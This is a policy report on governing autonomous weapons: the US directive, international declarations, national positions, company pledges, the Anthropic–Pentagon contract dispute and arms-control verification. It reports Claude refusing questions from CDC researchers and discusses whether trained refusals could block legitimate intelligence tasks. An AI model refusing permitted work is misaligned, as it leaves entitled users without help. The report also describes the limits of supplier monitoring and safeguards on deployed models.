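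The department remained as interested in drones as before, despite the missed target. Replicator had about $500 million in its first year. The budget request for fiscal 2026, published in mid-2025, was the first with a separate category for autonomy, for which it sought $13.4 billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers many kinds of uncrewed systems, armed and unarmed. Many of them would never need senior review. For example, a drone that navigates by itself is semi-autonomous under the directive if an operator still selects its targets.

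*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that by early July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had put the purchase of these systems under one manager. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out the manager's authority in *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. It covers drones, uncrewed vessels and ground robots, with exceptions for current major programmes. The manager reports to the deputy secretary, who also decides on waivers. The under secretary for research and engineering, who takes part in the first review, gives the manager administrative support. Both officials can still reject a weapon, but each now has a stake in delivering it on time.

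In September Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones across the armed forces. It is due to begin work by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The two officials planning it wrote in October that the department would use competitions, exercises and "combat performance" to decide which systems to buy in quantity (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). This is a sensible way to avoid buying drones that work only in demonstrations. But under the directive even a prototype counts as fielded once a unit has it for operational use, so an autonomous weapon needs its second approval before the department can see how well it performs in combat.

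Ordinary reviews are getting faster too. In a memo signed on 28 September, Hegseth told lawyers to finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using it. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be plenty for a familiar gun with a new mount, but it could be very short for a new detector that has to tell hostile drones from friendly aircraft. If an operator supervises the weapon, the defensive exemption may mean that no senior official reviews it afterwards.

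### How many weapons officials have reviewed

The public record contains almost nothing on this. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. In January 2023 an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons.

Perhaps no military service had proposed a weapon that needed review, or the exemptions covered every weapon the services wanted. Officials may also have reviewed secret programmes. Each explanation fits the record, and outsiders cannot judge how strict the process is without a list of approvals and refusals.

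There is better evidence on how well the department follows its wider AI guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The survey suggests that monitoring, which the directive requires for autonomous weapons, is not yet routine. It does not prove that anyone broke the directive, because some of the projects were at an early stage and some were not weapons. The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

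### What Congress has required

Congress has mostly asked to be kept informed. Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 defence authorization act requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports, until 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver. Members of those committees may therefore know much more than the public about the reviews, but neither section requires the department to keep the directive.

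The policy's main weakness is that the people who wrote the rule also grant the exceptions to it and can rewrite or revoke it. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. A foreign government has even less to rely on, since it cannot see the reviews and has no right to object if the rule changes.

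Still, the directive gives an engineer at an American arms company more practical guidance than anything agreed in Geneva. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that Washington looked set to oppose negotiations there on binding rules. The directive applies during development, when it is still cheap to add a data link or a better sensor. The department can also adapt it without waiting for 127 other states, though it took a decade to make the first major revision. The 90 days allowed for the latest revision could be used to weaken the rule as easily as to improve it.

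In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would put the review process into law. The Arms Control Association explains that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies more of what it requires. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The department would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the draft's supporters were not trying to stop autonomous weapons.

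A committee draft binds nobody until both chambers agree on a text and it becomes law. If these provisions survived, the department could no longer abolish the review on its own, and some designs that the directive permits would probably become unlawful. For example, a munition that can shut itself down but has no data link might pass both reviews under the 2023 rules, but it would be hard to approve under the Senate's draft because nobody could supervise it or call it off after launch.

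## Promises without a treaty: the military AI summits and the Political Declaration

The American directive governs only American forces, but in 2023 the United States tried to persuade other governments to adopt similar rules. On 16 February, three weeks after publishing the new directive, it announced a declaration at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands organised the summit, the first in a series. Governments use the declaration and the summits to make public promises about military AI of every kind, from payroll software to weapons. These promises are not legally binding, and no single state can block the others from making them.

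### What the Political Declaration commits states to

The final version, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, followed in November 2023 and contains ten measures. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI in "high-consequence applications", including weapons. People who use or approve these systems should have enough training to make "context-informed judgments" and reduce the risk of automation bias. Developers should give each system well-defined uses, test it throughout its life and add safeguards, such as a way to deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. The main passage on human responsibility calls for accountability, including by using these systems "within a responsible human chain of command and control".

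A commander could satisfy that passage by giving a lawful order to launch. None of the ten measures requires a person to approve each target, limits how long a weapon may search, or guarantees that somebody can call it off.

The first version called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase from the American directive, and for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* still criticised it for not specifying how much human oversight a weapon needs. By November both provisions had been removed. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, welcomed the revisions overall but urged Washington to double its efforts on nuclear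 weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they made no such promise about conventional ones.

The Declaration lists ten measures that states "should" take and, separately, what endorsing states "will" do: implement the measures, make their commitment public and "release appropriate information regarding their implementation". Outsiders could in principle check whether a government has published anything, but the Declaration sets no deadline or format, and each government decides which information is appropriate. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser who helped to develop the Declaration, and Chris Jenks, an Army legal adviser, confirm in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) that the Declaration adds no legal obligations. They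 also explain that the measure on transparency and auditing applies only to a state's own defence personnel.

Governments joined quickly. Wang's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* reports that the Declaration had 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023 and 45 less than two weeks later. By March 2024 there were 54, and the State Department invited them to a two-day meeting near Washington. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that the endorsers planned three working groups, to be chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. In October a Pentagon leader put the number at close to 60, the latest figure on record (DefenseScoop, 2024).

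The process stopped when the American administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security. The endorsements have no expiry date, but the United States no longer convenes the endorsing states to compare their progress. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered that October, the United States claimed to set the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI" and rejected global governance of the technology. Ten days later, in a General Assembly committee, it voted against a resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. The committee approved the resolution by 166 votes to 5, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend.

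### Who signed at A Coruña

The REAIM summits have continued without American leadership, but with less support.

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day; 45 by July | No | No |

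*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, is the source for China's position in 2023. Volpi Hiebert agrees with RSIS in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In a Reuters report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) writes that China stayed out of both earlier texts, but she treats the two summits as if they had produced a single document.

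The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the 45 endorsers, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Pakistan and Ukraine. The list does not include the United States, China, India, Israel or Russia, which the organisers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that Russian diplomats called the summits "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else.

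Waldersee reports no explanation from Washington or Beijing for declining. The American refusal fits the position US diplomats had taken at the UN in October. China's refusal is harder to explain, because its delegate spoke at the summit about openness and practical cooperation with all countries, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China may have disliked the more detailed text, as it apparently had the one from Seoul.

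Several delegates from other countries told Waldersee that tensions between the United States and Europe had made governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Both reasons probably played a part. A government unsure of its standing with the United States could avoid a political risk by not signing, whatever it thought of the contents.

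In late February, RSIS doubted whether there would be a fourth summit. Kenya has since announced one for Nairobi in April 2027.

### What a signatory has to do differently

REAIM's A Coruña text imposes no legal obligations on its signatories. It only "invites" states, companies and others to follow its recommendations. Its main sentence on human control is "AI-enabled decision support systems should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement." The next sentence says the nature and degree of human involvement should be appropriate to the context, the system's function, the operator's training and fatigue, and other factors. A second paragraph makes states and individuals, rather than machines and algorithms, responsible for decisions.

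The sentence covers tools such as Lavender and Maven, which the Geneva texts leave out because they are not weapons. But it would be hard to use against an army that approves targets in 20 seconds. The army could reply that an officer made each decision and the software only supported him. To show that the software had replaced his judgement, a critic would need to know how many targets he reviewed, how long he took and how often he refused. The document also recommends audit trails, incident reports and clear processes for investigation. These could supply that information, but the army would hold it, and states are to share information about their oversight only "where consistent with national security".

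The effect of either promise depends on where a country starts. Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's two senior reviews of autonomous weapons as an example of the oversight the Declaration calls for, and trace the Declaration's measure on bias to the department's existing ethical principles. By endorsing the Declaration, the United States therefore promised to keep doing what its own rules already required. But a ministry buying its first loitering munition without any policy on autonomy would have to name senior officials to oversee the purchase, define what the munition is for, arrange realistic tests, train the crews and decide how to shut it down if it malfunctioned.

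A Coruña's negotiators also left out three of the five core recommendations from an expert commission linked to the summits, according to RSIS. These were a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS finds the other two in the text, on following law and ethical principles and on national policies for human responsibility.

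### What six countries say about their own weapons

National policies show what governments are willing to promise when they choose their own words. The table draws on official statements and papers. Its last column excludes the law of armed conflict, which already binds all six countries.

| Country | Position on the human role | Development or only use? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
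| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" (2022 policy) | Both | Ministry of Defence staff, through internal rules |
| China | Prohibit "unacceptable" weapons, as defined by five characteristics (2022 paper) | Its 2018 call for a ban covered only use | No |
| Russia | Human control, in forms that each state chooses (2026 statement) | Refers to how weapons function | No |
| India | Human responsibility for the use of weapons must remain (2019 Geneva principles) | Whole life of the weapon | No |
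| Israel | Human judgement, including through design and planning (2026 statement) | Both | No |
| Ukraine | A responsible human chain of command (endorsed Declaration) | Both | No |

Britain's policy opposes creating or using weapons without such human involvement throughout their life. It sets no limits on how long or where a weapon may operate, and "involvement" could mean less than control. Still, the Ministry of Defence turned its AI principles into mandatory instructions for staff in November 2024, which gives British engineers more guidance than a diplomatic statement does. Ukraine has endorsed the same international documents as Britain. It told the UN in a submission that it had endorsed the Declaration and the texts from The Hague and Seoul, and it later endorsed the A Coruña text.

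China often appears among the supporters of a ban, but the ban it has described would cover very few weapons. In its 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, an unacceptable autonomous weapon has five characteristics:

1. It carries enough of a payload to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control during the whole task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
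5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The natural reading is that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five. A munition that searches a valley for tanks would then be acceptable if it had an abort command, because somebody could stop it. Without the command, it would still be acceptable, because it attacks tanks rather than anything it meets. Even the Russian V2U, after its designers removed the modem, would probably be acceptable, because Ukrainian engineers found a standard object detector inside and no evidence that it learned new abilities in flight.

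Existing law forbids weapons with the fourth characteristic, and no commander would want one with the fifth. China could therefore support a ban on such weapons and keep every autonomous weapon it is likely to build, much as the major powers could give up blinding lasers because no army depended on them. Other states could accept China's support as a starting point, but they would have to widen the definition for the ban to restrain anyone.

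Russia's position avoids definitions. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate at the September preparatory meeting wanted each state to choose how to exercise human control. In practice, the A Coruña text also lets each government judge how much human involvement is appropriate, but its signatories have accepted a list of factors to consider and agreed that they should keep records, so critics at least have something to measure them against.

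### Do voluntary promises change anything?

The argument for these promises is mainly about speed and practice. Within nine months the United States had revised its Declaration and gathered 32 endorsers, while the Geneva talks took five years to produce eleven principles. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official when the Declaration came out, now argues for the summits from outside government. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn observe that armies are already deploying AI under a patchwork of policies, or none, and want to learn how to use it safely. If an experienced country shares its test plans, a small country can avoid repeating its mistakes now, instead of waiting for a treaty that may enter into force in the 2030s. Madeline Mortelmans, then a senior Pentagon official, made a similar case after the meeting in March 2024. She told Breaking Defense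 (*US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push for safer*, 2024) that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper" but was about state practice.

The argument against non-binding promises is that a government can sign and carry on as before. But if signing had no consequences, more governments would have signed at A Coruña than the 45 that did. Afina's account suggests that some expected a more concrete text to hurt them, if only through embarrassment when a critic quoted it back to them. This is modest evidence that the details matter, since others did not sign for unrelated reasons.

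Better evidence would be a government cancelling, delaying or redesigning a weapon because of one of these texts, but there is no clear public example. Britain's 2024 instructions are not one, because they put into effect principles that the ministry had published before the first summit. Ukraine has endorsed all four documents and still aims for full autonomy in its drones. That does not break any of its promises, because none of the documents rules out full autonomy, but it suggests how little they constrain a country at war. Ministries seldom explain why they add a test or drop a feature, so outsiders may have missed small changes.

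The American record is the most discouraging for supporters. The United States wrote the Declaration, recruited dozens of countries and then abandoned the process within two years of the final text. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to remove "bureaucratic barriers" to military AI and, according to Volpi Hiebert, foresaw AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". No foreign government could hold Washington to its earlier promises. The order did not necessarily contradict the Declaration, because the Declaration's measures are loose enough to fit very different policies.

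Similar pressure could weaken what the remaining signatories do. At A Coruña, speakers on the opening panel recommended shortening military procurement, although the summit's document calls for thorough testing at every stage. A contributor to Just Security objected that procurement takes time partly because engineers must check that a system works.

A voluntary promise has changed a weapons programme before. In October 1995, weeks after Defense Secretary William Perry renounced lasers designed to blind, the Pentagon cancelled the Army's rifle-mounted laser. States adopted the laser protocol at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much the promise alone contributed. Perry had named a type of weapon and ran the department that was buying one. But the Declaration and the summit texts name no weapon that an endorsing state would have to give up.

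## What AI companies and drone makers have promised, and what happened when it was tested

Some companies have been more specific than governments about the weapons they would not help to build. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute organised a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 160 organisations and 2,400 people signed it, including Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, DeepMind's three founders and Elon Musk. Nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept it. In February 2026 Musk's company xAI agreed that the Pentagon could use its AI model, Grok, on classified networks for any lawful purpose. There is no public evidence that Grok selects targets, so the agreement does not show that Musk broke the pledge, but its terms gave xAI no ground to object if the Pentagon lawfully used Grok to select them.

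### Google and the robot makers

Google made its own promise in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System. It let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. In February 2025 it removed that exclusion. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, a standard that most lawful weapons would meet. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge as a founder of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and cited global competition for leadership in AI. Google had made its original promise only to the public, and no customer or court could hold it to the old wording. A year after the change, more than 100 of its workers asked for limits on how the US military uses the company's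 Gemini models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026).

In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. In 2023 US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from what appeared to be a Unitree robot dog, and in 2024 the Chinese army displayed a similar robot carrying a rifle. Unitree said it did not sell to the army, which may well be true, since a buyer can get the robots from a dealer and bolt on a gun. The six companies had promised to review customers' plans when possible, but they had no control over a robot after its sale.

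### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, set limits on the model's use in its terms for the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

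Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the second limit mainly as a matter of reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argues that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and cannot match the judgement of trained troops. He wrote that such weapons might still prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

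The limit was narrower than many headlines suggested. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the selection of targets and the attack. A munition that finds its own targets while an operator watches and can abort the attack would count as autonomous under the Geneva description, but arguably not under his. His definition also leaves out decision-support systems. Press reports said the military used Claude to help with targeting in the war with Iran. If an officer had approved each of Claude's proposals after 20 seconds, that would not have broken Anthropic's terms.

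### What the Pentagon demanded

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

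The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that it wanted to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", Common Dreams reported. "Involvement" is a loose word, since an officer who only sets a search area is involved. But the department mainly objected to letting a supplier decide. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department.

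The two sides also describe the negotiations differently. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that in December Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. He described this as an approval role in operations. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit its technology case by case. Both accounts could be honest, because the company may have thought that allowing exceptions by telephone was flexible, while a commander with minutes to act would see it as asking a supplier for permission.

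Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The executive had raised the matter with another software supplier. The court papers don't establish whether the concern was moral, legal or technical. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

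Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the threats were inconsistent, since the first treated Claude as dangerous and the second treated it as essential.

### Two designations and two courts

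At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal papers, dated 3 March, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The California court found no evidence of this. A deployed Claude model does not change, Anthropic cannot access it to alter it or shut it down, and the department tests each new version before use. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal on the contract, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company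 of sabotage.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit the definition of an adversary. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She never required the department to buy Claude. When she granted a temporary injunction in March, she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

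The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It applied the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may manipulate a product's function. Two of the three judges reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. They accepted that it did so "with noble intentions" but held that motives don't matter under the statute.

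By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited a case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which Claude had refused researchers' questions. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to resolve the problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also requires malicious intent.

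The courts also disagreed about why the department had acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for its public statements. The majority in Washington found that it excluded the company for refusing a contract term and that the exclusion had no connection to the company's advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Lin's reading better fits the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts, but the majority's fits the fact that no company lost its contracts over speech alone.

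Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would grant it, because it had reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

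No decision on the request had been reported by the start of December 2026. Lin's permanent injunction still blocked the first designation, but the second remained in force, so the department could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an eyewitness account of the July hearing, a provision in a defence spending bill would forbid designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. It is not known whether Congress will keep the provision.

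### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified networks. It said it had a red line against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, which sounded like the limit the department had just refused to accept. The contract wording OpenAI published is weaker. It permits all lawful purposes and bars the department from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

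The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so a munition that passed the department's reviews could search for targets by itself without breaching the clause. OpenAI argued that later policy changes would not loosen the contract, because it refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. That would help if the department weakened the directive, but the 2023 version already allows autonomous weapons.

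OpenAI's technical limits go further. It agreed to supply its models only through the cloud and not on devices such as drones, to run its own filters, and to have security-cleared staff involved. A drone whose link has been jammed cannot reach a model in a data centre, so it cannot use OpenAI's models in the final stage of an attack. The terms restrict earlier decisions less. A model in the cloud could choose 50 targets and send their coordinates to 50 munitions before launch, and whether that is allowed depends again on the contract and on what the filters detect.

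Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo to staff, which is described in the California court's order. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but his criticism fits the contractual clause well. It is less apt for the cloud restriction, since Anthropic had no comparable way to monitor how the department used Claude. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned in March and said that lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI amended it within days, mainly to strengthen the limits on domestic surveillance. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also includes a brief that some OpenAI and Google employees filed in support of Anthropic.

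### What weapon makers say about the human role

Companies that build weapons usually promise that a person stays in charge, but they leave much of that person's role undefined. They rarely promise to keep autonomy out of the weapons.

The American company Anduril sells Bolt-M, a small drone with an explosive charge. Anduril says the operator decides where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike, and that the software can finish the attack if the link to the operator fails. This is terminal guidance like that commonly used in Ukraine, and a person chooses the target. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, has also said that all the company's weapons have a kill switch. A switch that depends on radio would stop working when the link failed, which is when the drone relies most on its software.

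Helsing, a German company, says a human stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions with its HX-2 strike drone. It also advertises that the HX-2 can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a continuous data connection. The two claims are compatible if the operator picks the target first and the drone only finds it again. If the drone searches for new targets after losing contact, an operator "on the loop" cannot veto the strike.

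Anduril's and Helsing's product descriptions don't establish whether a customer could remove the human step through a setting or an update. A manufacturer's claim is weak evidence either way, as the conflicting accounts of the Kargu-2 in Libya showed.

Drone makers may have little control over how their software is used. Lorenz Meier, the founder of Auterion, whose guidance kits went to Ukraine, created PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot program for drones. Its licence lets anyone copy and change it for any purpose. The Russian V2U drone reportedly ran a free object detector too. An army that builds a weapon from such parts doesn't need a supplier's consent to let the weapon choose targets.

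### Where a supplier's control ends

A supplier can try to limit military use of its product in several ways, but most of them become less effective once the customer runs the product on its own systems.

| Lever | What the supplier can do | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | Prohibit a use and cancel the contract after a breach | The supplier may never learn of the breach |
| Trained refusals | Make the model decline certain requests | The model may not know what its answer is for |
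| Cloud service | Filter requests, watch for misuse, suspend access | A weapon that works without a link does not use the cloud |
| Updates | Withhold new versions | The old version keeps working |
| Refusing to sell | Keep the product away from the customer | Other suppliers and free software |

Anthropic relied mostly on the first. Fortune reported that the company also enforced its limits through safeguards built into Claude, but the California court found that for the Pentagon the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts. A monitoring tool in the government version scored the prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not read the scores. If an officer had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, the company would probably have learned of it only from press reports.

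A model's refusals still work on a closed network, which makes them stronger than a contract clause. But a request to find the armoured vehicles in a photograph looks the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or to a munition. The model could enforce the limit only by refusing both, which would make it useless for intelligence. Refusals have also carried a legal risk since September 2026, when the D.C. Circuit treated them as the manipulation that justified excluding Anthropic. A supplier with a vague clause and no refusals would have faced less legal risk in that court.

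Refusing to sell works only if nearly everyone refuses. If each of *k* suppliers independently refuses with probability *q*, the chance that at least one accepts is

P = 1 − qᵏ

If each of five suppliers had an 80% chance of refusing, the department would still find a willing one about 67% of the time. The department's real odds are better, because a company becomes more likely to accept after it sees a rival lose its contracts, and OpenAI accepted within hours of seeing this happen.

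### Who should set the limits

The department appeals to democracy, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Luckey took the government's side on those grounds. A supplier with a veto could also use it in ways that Anthropic's supporters would dislike, such as refusing to help defend a particular ally. And soldiers who have built a plan around a model may die if it declines a task halfway through. The D.C. Circuit found that fear reasonable, and anyone who wants weapons to behave predictably should share it.

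This is a good argument against hidden or sudden restrictions. It is weaker against a restriction that the supplier states before the sale, because the customer can then buy something else. Amodei accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help with the change. Makers of ordinary equipment routinely set such limits. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, specifies the load at which a wing may fail, and people don't regard that as taking command of the air force.

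A manufacturer can produce the tests behind its load limit, but Amodei gave no error rate at which Claude would become acceptable and no trial that would settle the question. Without them, it is hard to tell a judgement about reliability from a moral objection. Anthropic had both, since it also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A company may decline work on moral grounds too, but then it cannot expect the customer to defer to its engineering expertise.

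The argument that elected government should set the limits also has a weakness, because legislators have set hardly any. "All lawful uses" leaves the question to law that has no specific rule on autonomous weapons, and to a directive that the department can waive or rewrite. The maker should therefore be free to refuse in advance, but its refusal is a poor substitute for legislation. The review process in the Senate's June draft would apply to every supplier, including those that had accepted "any lawful use" without asking what it allowed.

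## How existing arms treaties are verified, and why autonomy is harder to inspect

Even if every army and supplier accepted the same rule on autonomous weapons, each government would want evidence that its rivals were following it. Verification means collecting and analyzing information to judge whether a party to a treaty is meeting its obligations. It never catches every violation. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense. If the other side broke a treaty in a militarily significant way, Nitze wanted to "detect such violation in time to respond effectively". Inspections that fall short of this standard can still deter a government that is unsure whether it would get away with cheating.

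Inspectors who learn enough to rule out a breach may also learn how to defeat the weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a Center for a New American Security study of past agreements, gives this as one reason states seldom agree to limit arms. Even good inspections leave some doubt, and leaders have to decide how much they can accept. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* therefore describes the final verdict on compliance as political.

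### Chemical weapons: declarations, visits and samples

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. Members declare their stocks and the factories that handle chemicals on the treaty's lists. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then sends inspectors, who compare the declared quantities with what they find and may take samples. Their instruments can identify a nerve agent or its ingredients from a tiny amount. Inspectors can set the instruments to show only listed chemicals, so that a company's other products stay secret. They watched members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, and the United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

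Any member can request a short-notice challenge inspection of a site that a government has not declared. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment but cannot refuse the visit. Yet no state has used this power, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Governments may fear that finding nothing would clear a guilty state.

Inspectors generally do best at sites a government has declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recounts how nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared facilities until the 1990s and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In each case, the state abandoned its weapons programme or others discovered it before there was a bomb. Building a bomb takes years, so there was still time to respond even though the inspections had failed.

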